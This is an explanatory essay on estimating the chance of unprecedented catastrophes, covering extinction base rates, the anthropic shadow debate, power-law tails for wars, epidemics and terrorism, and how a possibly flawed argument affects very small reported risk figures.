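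Beck recommends leaving the base rate only when underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and describes a case in which he stayed too close to it himself. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so a forecaster could have put the chance of it happening in the next year anywhere between 0% and 20%. Neither period contained anything much like a pandemic that closed factories and shops around the world, and inflation surged. Beck admits that this kind of change is much easier to recognise afterwards.

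### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The number of past human extinctions is necessarily zero, but humans have survived for a very long time. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies the zero-event method to that survival time, which reflects every natural hazard, including those nobody has thought of. Adding up the risks from a list of hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could omit some because nobody can be sure the list is complete.

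If extinction comes at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Our species would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, and a one-in-a-million chance at a rate of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 10% bound to 1 in 870,000.

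These percentages measure how well each rate fits the record, not the probability that the rate is correct. Estimating that probability again requires a prior, but the record is so long that only an extreme prior would make a high rate probable. The bounds also agree with other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

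Supervolcanoes are the awkward case. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. That rate would come close to the outer bound if each eruption threatened extinction, but they probably do not. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, may have reduced humanity to a small remnant, but that theory is controversial. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

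The bound limits how much of the total extinction risk can come from nature, provided that humanity's survival so far is fair evidence. It covers all natural hazards together, so it does not help identify a particular catastrophe.

### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's survival might not be fair evidence that catastrophes that cause human extinction are rare, because such a catastrophe would have left no one to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the title phrase for the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe for this reason. They argued that this anthropic shadow makes historical records understate the most destructive hazards.

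They used a simple model, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out on his own. In a given stretch of the past, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens humans survive with probability Q. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, where the probability of a catastrophe (P) is 0.5 and the probability of surviving it (Q) is 0.1. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets and 50 of those survive, so 550 still have inhabitants. Only 50 of the 550, or one in eleven, have a catastrophe on record. The true probability, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. As Q falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates"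 for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

They say the problem affects hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Their examples are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares. As a possible illustration, they plot the known impact craters by size and age. The chart has almost no large, recent craters, and the one clear exception is from the impact 65 million years ago that probably killed the dinosaurs. If an object 100 kilometres across had struck in the last million years, we would not exist, so they argue that the absence of such an impact from the record does not show that these impacts are vanishingly rare.

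Evidence from beyond Earth avoids this difficulty. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and people would be alive to see the results whether the counts were high or low.

The hardest case is vacuum decay, a speculative event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. Some people feared that a particle accelerator might set it off. The physicists Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays produce more violent collisions than any accelerator, and that the Earth and the Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument. Nobody would survive vacuum decay, so in their view a long history without it is no evidence of how likely it is. Astronomers could not observe it elsewhere either, because the destruction would travel at the speed of light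 and reach us along with the first light from it.

### A way round the problem

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already found evidence they thought was free of the bias. For most of the disasters physicists had imagined, this evidence came from other planets. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole, and people on Earth could have noticed if one had. For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed.

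Habitable planets have been forming for most of the history of the universe. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an astronomical estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives to time t when destruction comes on average once every τ years. This gives the distribution of formation dates that observers should expect to find. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would find a date that late, and if τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would.

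Tegmark and Bostrom used the second limit, rounded to one event per billion years, to bound the risk from particle accelerators. If nature produces the dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, accelerators add a risk of at most one in a trillion a year. They note that the method does not cover dangers that arise only with a particular technology, such as nuclear weapons or engineered microbes.

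### Long survival as evidence

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no bias to avoid. In his Supervolcano model, one person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives an eruption with chance Q. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He finds from the rocks that eruptions came before a certain fraction of the generations, none of which ended life. Thomas says that if the history is long enough, Jack should believe P is close to that fraction, just as he would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses.

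Thomas agrees with Ćirković and colleagues that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because a world with frequent eruptions seldom has survivors. The first consideration raises Jack's estimate of the rate, and the second lowers it by the same amount.

For example, using the numbers from the earlier model, let Q be 0.1 and suppose Jack has eleven periods of history with one eruption. He wants to compare an eruption rate of one in two per period with a rate of one in eleven.

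| What Jack knows | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given no fatal one | 39% | 10% | The higher, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The lower, by about 72 to 1 |

A coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses favours the lower rate by the same 72 to 1. The cancellation does not depend on the numbers. Once Jack knows that there were k eruptions, the chance that none was fatal is Q^k, whatever the value of P, so learning that none was fatal gives him no further evidence about P.

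The factor of 5.5 therefore applies when the true rate is already known. Somebody who knows that the rate is one in two should expect survivors to find eruptions in one period out of eleven, but it does not follow that survivors who find one in eleven should conclude that the rate is one in two. Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor relies on a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

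Much of the shadow's appeal comes from its resemblance to survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, because he picked only people who had survived. If he had picked ten young people at random, and all of them had lived to 100 on that diet, he would have learned a great deal. Thomas thinks our position could be more like the second case, because nobody searched through many planets and chose the Earth for having survived.

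A defender of the shadow can answer that centenarians and coins are poor comparisons, because Jack would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. Thomas replies with the example of Jill, who lives on Mars, faces no volcanoes and studies the Earth's history. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so nobody would object if she took its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack and Jill can share all their knowledge of geology and history. Jack then knows only one thing that Jill does not, which is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

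Thomas applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay. The universe has lasted at least 13.7 billion years in our neighbourhood, and if that counts as ordinary evidence, it rules out an average interval below about 4.5 billion years at the 95% level. This limit is stricter than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained without using survival as evidence. Counting survival as evidence would also restore the part of Hut and Rees's argument that relies on it.

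### Assumptions that would revive the shadow

Thomas's argument fails for anyone who believes that their own existence can never be evidence because they could not have observed the alternative. The first row of the table then drops out and only the upward correction remains. But that belief is hard to hold consistently. Suppose someone has two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. They pick one at random, point it at themselves, pull the trigger and live. If survival were no evidence, they would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. Yet people who kept the same gun would survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about once in 1,000 for people who switched.

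The anthropic shadow can also return if there are many inhabited planets and people reason in a particular way about which observer they happen to be. With enough planets, somebody will be alive at our stage of history even if catastrophes are frequent. If I treat myself as a random draw from only the observers at that stage, I was certain to find a history of survival behind me, so that history is no evidence of how often catastrophes happen. If I also include observers at earlier stages, survival to a late stage becomes informative again. "The same stage" is also unclear outside a toy model, since it could refer to the age of the planet, of life or of language.

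The two best-known rules for such reasoning do not by themselves produce an anthropic shadow. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some class of observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat their own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. Suppose a cold war destroys humanity 99% of the time in a dangerous world and 10% of the time in a safer one, the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, and all surviving worlds end up with the same population. Under either rule, somebody born after the cold war should favour the safer world by 90 to 1.

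The rules can give different answers when the worlds that are still possible have different populations. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary circumstances, when they know who they are, though he expects this to be controversial. Others might apply the principle earlier, to an imagined state in which people know that they exist but not which person they are. Learning "I am Jacob" then favours worlds with few people, so a world with 10 inhabitants is favoured over one with 100 by ten to one. Fatal eruptions keep the population small, so this reasoning would make them seem likelier. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. The same reasoning would apply to Jill on Mars, whose existence never depended on the volcanoes, so the bias it creates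 is not the one that Ćirković and colleagues described.

Philosophers still disagree about the foundations of anthropic reasoning. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, reaches a view close to Thomas's by a different argument, that observers have no special role and ordinary methods for uncertain selection are enough. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that the data one might have seen are hypothetical in ordinary statistics, whereas in anthropic problems other people may actually be seeing them. Defenders of the anthropic shadow could use this difference to support their case.

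Turchin (2022) accepted the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, which came out before Thomas's paper. He thought it would shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. He worried more that a sterilising catastrophe might be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it. If Thomas is right, our survival gives no reason to think that such a catastrophe is overdue.

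Thomas has the stronger argument about the original model. Ćirković and colleagues leave part of the evidence out of their calculation without stating the assumption about observers that might justify doing so.

The bound on natural extinction would probably hold even if he were wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for the shadow by supposing that humans must pass some further step, such as language or science, before they can study their own past. They then recalculated the bound using only histories in which humans get that far. If the step can happen by chance at any time, the bound loosens by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species to reach the step would be those that reached it early, so they would look back on a short history.

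The bound disappears only if a step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because signs of modern human behaviour appear in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas thinks even the small correction is unnecessary, because humans know both that they have lasted 200,000 years and that they have become observers, and including both facts in the calculation gives the original bound.

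### Risks that humans create

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over those 200,000 years. Our ancestors faced asteroids and volcanoes but not nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about nuclear risk. The same method applied to the 80 years since 1945 rules out, at the 10% level, only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 35. This bound is 2,500 times weaker than 1 in 87,000 because the period is 2,500 times shorter.

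Human activity can also amplify natural hazards. Air travel could carry a disease to populations it would never have reached in the past, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The old record is still of some use. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it at least 14 times, or 870 times if the tightest bound on the past risk is right.

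They suspect that human-made risks are larger than natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. Both probabilities are guesses, and 1962 was not a typical year.

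One way to set a base rate for a new technology is to start from all earlier technologies. People have developed a great many, and none appears on the list of catastrophes since 1500 as a cause in its own right. If a hundred major technologies have caused no such catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of causing one over its whole history. Anyone who thinks a particular invention is much more dangerous should be able to explain what sets it apart. New technology has also prevented catastrophes, most obviously famines.

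This estimate is not enough by itself, partly because it depends on how many technologies we count. Counting a thousand instead of a hundred would lower it to 0.1%, and nobody can say how many there have been. The clean record also depends on how people classify events. The Second World War counts as a war rather than a technological catastrophe, although it could not have killed so many people without bombers, tanks and railways. Most inventions could not harm the whole world, so the safety record of refrigerators is little evidence that engineered viruses are safe.

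A narrower class would contain only things that share features with past causes of mass death. Pathogens copy themselves and spread, armies coordinate large numbers of people, and the worst natural disasters are enormous from the start. Humans were adaptable, coordinated and equipped with tools when they reached new continents, and they helped drive many large animals to extinction. Engineered pathogens resemble natural ones, nuclear weapons have effects on the scale of a natural disaster, and AI systems can be copied, adapt quickly and work in groups. A forecaster who uses this class has a reason to estimate a higher risk than the general rate for technologies. But she chose the features after deciding what to worry about, and she might leave out other inventions that share some of them, such as the printing press or the internet.

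The broad class is a fair starting point when nothing else is known about an invention, and it guards against treating novelty alone as a danger. It is much less useful once somebody can describe a plausible way for a technology to kill people on a global scale. The technologies for which this is easiest to describe have records of a few decades at most, so estimates of their risk have to rely almost entirely on reasoning about how they work.

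## How likely is an event larger than any on record?

Researchers estimate the chance of a war or pandemic larger than any so far by fitting a curve to the sizes of past events and extending it beyond the largest one. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve at its far end, where there is the least data.

### Power-law tails

The usual starting point is a power law. In a power-law tail, the chance that an event exceeds size x falls in proportion to x raised to the power −α:

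P(size > x) = C · x^(−α)

Here C is a constant, and the tail exponent α sets how quickly larger events become rarer. If α is 1, an event 100 times larger is 100 times rarer. If α is 1.5, that event is 1,000 times rarer, because 100^1.5 = 1,000. Some papers report α + 1 or 1/α instead, so readers have to convert the figures before comparing them.

Researchers with only a short record often cannot tell such values apart. Suppose they have data on fifty wars that each killed at least 10,000 people, and three of them killed more than 100,000. The chance of getting exactly three that large is about 14% whether α is 1 or 1.5. Yet the chance that the next such war kills at least a million people is 1 in 100 if α is 1 and 1 in 1,000 if α is 1.5. Using the exact size of every war would improve the estimate of α, but with fifty wars the margin of error would still be more than a quarter in each direction.

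When α is 1 or less, the average size is infinite. Suppose α is 1 and events are grouped by size: 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, 100,000 to a million, and so on. Events in each group are ten times larger than those in the group before but a tenth as common, so every group adds the same amount to the average. A pure power law has no upper limit, so the groups never end and the average is infinite. If α is below 1, each group adds more than the one before. If α is 1.5, each group adds only about a third as much as the one before, and the average is finite.

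Any real sample still has an average, but it depends mostly on whether the sample includes an extremely large event. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that the heights of Americans follow a power law with the same average as now, 1.7 metres. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone measuring people at random would measure many tiny people and estimate the average far too low, until a single giant sharply raised the estimate.

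### An attack the size of September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely it was that at least one attack anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York. Their database held 13,274 deadly terrorist events. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, more than five times as many as the next deadliest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

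They removed the New York attack from the data so that it could not raise the estimate. They then drew a random sample from the remaining events, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to the sampled attacks that killed at least ten people. They used the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill at least 2,749 people. They repeated this process 10,000 times and averaged the results to allow for uncertainty about the fitted curve.

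They did this for a power law, with α at about 1.4, and for two curves that eventually fall faster, a log-normal (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) and a stretched exponential. Statistical tests gave them no good reason to prefer any of the three. They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021, each assuming a different number of deadly attacks a year.

| Tail model | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
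|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When the computer chose where the tail begins, the power-law estimate for 1968–2007 rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the size of the attack was no statistical fluke, and the estimates from every curve support that conclusion. They got a similar answer from data that stopped in 1998, so an analyst could have made the estimate before the attack. The estimate would have shown that an attack of that size was quite possible, but not where, when or how it would happen.

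The estimate also depends on how the attacks are grouped. International attacks made up only 12% of the database, but when Clauset and Woodard fitted them separately, they got a 48% chance of one as large as the New York attack. A subset of attacks cannot be more likely to include one that large than the full set, so this estimate and the 30% for all attacks cannot both be right. Fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56%.

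All these figures rest on the assumption that attacks are independent and that the process producing them never changes. Paddock (2013) notes in *Editorial* that several statisticians questioned this assumption in a published discussion of the paper. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumption will probably fail in the long run. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts depend more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve.

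### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated α at 0.62, which would make the theoretical average infinite.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020, moved to infinity while ordinary death tolls hardly changed. They fitted their curve on the stretched scale, then converted the results back. This gave an average, which they call the "shadow mean", of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the records.

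If α is 0.62 and the curve stops at 7.7 billion deaths, epidemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity still account for nearly 60% of the expected deaths from large epidemics. Only two of the 72 epidemics killed that large a share, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death. Estimates of the death toll from the Plague of Justinian range from 25 million to 100 million.

Cirillo and Taleb tested whether bad data could have produced their result. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which every death toll changed at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 that left out between one and seven epidemics. The average still appeared to be infinite. Estimates for Justinian's plague differ by much more than 20%, with the highest four times the lowest, but they report the same conclusions when they use the lowest or highest estimate of each toll.

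A more serious problem is that only about 25 epidemics lie above the threshold. The standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report implies a 95% interval for α from about 0.4 to 1.7. An epidemic 100 times larger is only six times rarer at the low end of that interval, but about 2,000 times rarer at the high end. They concede in a footnote that with more data, the estimated average could turn out to be finite.

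The physicist Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, could fit the death tolls from the same 72 epidemics equally well. Artificial death tolls he generated from a log-normal showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. The fitted α also kept rising as he raised the cut-off for a large epidemic, whereas a true power law would give a stable value.

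Corral is right that the data do not determine the shape of the tail, but his alternative is not reassuring. If death tolls cannot exceed the world population, his fitted log-normal implies an average of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the recorded average and twice the 7 million that Cirillo and Taleb calculated for epidemics of all sizes.

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) describes a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance of an unprecedented event without choosing a curve. The limit holds whatever the shape of the tail, but in some of the paper's tests it was frequently too high.

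Epidemics may also become more or less frequent. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) allowed for this in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, using a list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments changed how epidemics end. They could calculate intensity, defined as deaths per year divided by world population, for 182 of the epidemics. The intensities fitted a single curve with a power-law tail and an α of 0.71, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold.

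Marani and colleagues combined this fixed curve with the changing number of outbreaks to estimate how often an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur.

| Assumed rate of outbreaks | Average interval |
|---|---|
| As around 1918 | 91 years |
| Constant, using a standard method | 235 years |
| As in 2000–2019 | 400 years |
| Three times the rate in 2000–2019 | 127 years |

They consider a tripling plausible over the coming decades, because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases.

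The 400-year figure is also sensitive to the shape of the tail. By the same method, an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 comes about every 59 years. The 1918 influenza was 17 times as intense, so if α were 1 instead of 0.71 between those two intensities, an epidemic like it would come about every 1,000 years. Marani and colleagues give a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for the 400-year figure, but this accounts only for errors of up to 50% in the historical records.

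In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should now be expected at least once every 12,000 years on average. The most intense epidemic in their record, in 1918, killed about one in every 175 people per year, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond anything they observed.

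Some hazards have lighter tails. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) reports that deaths from climate extremes have a heavy tail but a finite average.

### War and the peace since 1945

Records of war have similar problems. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and found an α of about 0.65. After scaling casualties to today's population, they estimated that the true average for large conflicts was about twice the recorded average. The ratio ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 depending on where they started the tail.

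The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is one of the largest events on Cirillo and Taleb's list, with 13 million deaths. The true number could be a tenth of that, because the fall in the Chinese tax census count may partly reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors after the rebellion. Historians also group many separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, which creates very large "wars" that may not have been single events. Cirillo and Taleb varied the data in several ways, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of their resampled versions.

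No war since 1945 has approached the size of the Second World War, and some scholars believe that large wars have become less likely. Clauset tested this with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

Clauset simulated histories of war by keeping the dates on which wars began and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record, as if nothing had changed in 1945. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940, so the postwar peace is not statistically unusual. Large wars would have to remain as infrequent as they were from 1940 to 2003 for about another century before there was enough statistical evidence alone to conclude that something had changed.

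The 62% is calculated by assuming that nothing had changed, so it can't be read as the probability that this assumption is true. With so few large wars, Clauset could easily have missed a real improvement, and he says he cannot rule one out. If the process has stayed the same, there is a 43% chance in any century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Nautilus quotes him as saying that a model that included who was fighting and why might make it possible to tell sooner whether anything has changed.

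Other researchers have identified possible turning points around 1950 or 1965, in several studies cited in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020). In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel measure wars by battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, which is useful for estimating how likely a random person is to die in one. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline. Per-capita and absolute measures are both legitimate, but a planner who wants to know how many people the next war could kill needs the absolute numbers.

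None of these curves includes what causes an event to become large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) looked for a cause in battle deaths, year by year, in wars from 1946 to 2008. It found that large wars usually become large by escalating, and seldom because they start with intense fighting or last unusually long. With each additional year of war, there is about a 10% chance that annual deaths will roughly double and a 1% chance that they will rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but the paper found no such tendency in wars between states.

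Their simulations reproduced the sizes of civil wars without any adjustment. For wars between states, they had yearly figures for only 22 conflicts, so they used the escalation pattern from civil wars, multiplied the first year's deaths by 20 and doubled the speed of escalation. The simulated wars then closely matched the record since 1823, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers tried several versions of the model.

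Escalation also makes the size of a war very hard to forecast. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most simulated death tolls fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Even someone who correctly identified the next civil war would have little idea how many people it would kill.

### When the tail decides how much to spend

Cost-benefit analysts multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. This works well if leaving out the most extreme outcomes doesn't change the total much. The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some catastrophes, those outcomes affect the total too much to be left out.

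He points out that nobody knows how widely the outcomes could vary, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely, which gives the forecast a heavier tail than a bell curve even if the outcomes themselves follow one. Economists also commonly assume that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, and that this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, the heavy tail and the unlimited harm can make the expected loss infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

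Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and added an allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these estimates "unbelievably crude". To keep the expected loss finite, he placed a very large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation or the natural world. The results then depend heavily on that value, and he argued that this could matter more than the discount rate, which economists use to mark down future harms.

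The main reply came from another climate economist, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. He showed that a heavy tail is not enough to make the loss infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a heavier tail, and let η measure how strongly people dislike risk. In his simplified version, where η is above 1, the expected loss is finite only if

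η < k + 2

With k at 1.5 and η at 2.5, the loss is finite. With k at 1 and η at 3.5, it is infinite.

Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. If it were, the world should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^20. He added that the theorem does not include policies. If no measure could stop the very largest asteroids, the chance of one striking would not affect how much the world should spend on deflecting smaller ones.

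Nordhaus is more convincing about infinite losses, but much of Weitzman's warning still holds, because rare, extreme events can account for most of a finite expected loss. Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether they do, using the example of how close to an earthquake fault people may build. Planners first work out the best minimum distance while ignoring any earthquake less likely than 1% a year, then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best distance settles at around 100 metres, they can safely ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, it depends on earthquakes that nobody has recorded.

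## What is a tiny probability worth if the reasoning behind it may be wrong?

Experts sometimes put the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened at one in a billion or less. They reach such figures by reasoning from theory, since there are no past cases to count. The figure is only as reliable as that reasoning, and even careful experts make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments.

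Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very low estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the experts' argument is sound. Their calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the case in which it is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

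Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks so solid that we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument were flawed, the chance of catastrophe would still be only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

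The same two assumptions make much less difference to higher estimates.

| Reported probability | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 in a million |

The reported probabilities in the top two rows differ by a factor of 100, but the corrected ones differ by only 10%. A planner therefore has little reason to rank one hazard above the other, and the quality of the arguments may matter more than the figures. Suppose the one-in-a-billion estimate came from a hasty argument with a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, and the one-in-ten-million estimate came from a thoroughly checked argument with a 1-in-10,000 chance. The corrected probabilities would then be about 10 in a million and 0.2 in a million, which reverses the ranking.

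Ord and colleagues argue that extra doubt should raise an estimate of one in a billion, because that figure is so close to zero that almost any other value is higher. They accept that doubt could as easily lower an ordinary estimate, and that their own argument could be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that the reported figure should stand, the estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

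### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They then build a model by deciding which bodies to include and estimating their positions, speeds and masses, and finally they do the calculation. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose:

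P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate, given the theory) · P(calculation correct)

If each part has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3-in-1,000 chance.

Ord and colleagues give examples of each kind of failure. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

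The frequency of such errors is harder to estimate. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in every 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. To estimate how often people make arithmetic errors even when a mistake can be fatal, Ord and colleagues use studies of hospitals. These typically found errors in about 5% of drug administrations, and 15% to 40% of those errors were wrong doses, so about 1% to 2% of administrations involved a wrong dose. Because risk analysts have more time to check their work, Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

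None of this evidence comes from safety reports. Journals never retract many of their flawed papers, so counting retractions may understate how common serious errors are, but many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) cites evidence of flawed statistics in about a tenth of the work sampled from two elite journals. He suggests that a physics safety assessment may have roughly a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance of being in error. That estimate seems too high for errors that matter, because most of the flaws in the journals were rounding and transcription mistakes, which would rarely overturn a safety case.

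### The safety case for particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

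Ord and colleagues say that the safety case contained a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. The safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the original argument was sound on this point and the correction was the mistake. Either way, capable researchers published a mistaken argument about whether a collider could destroy the world.

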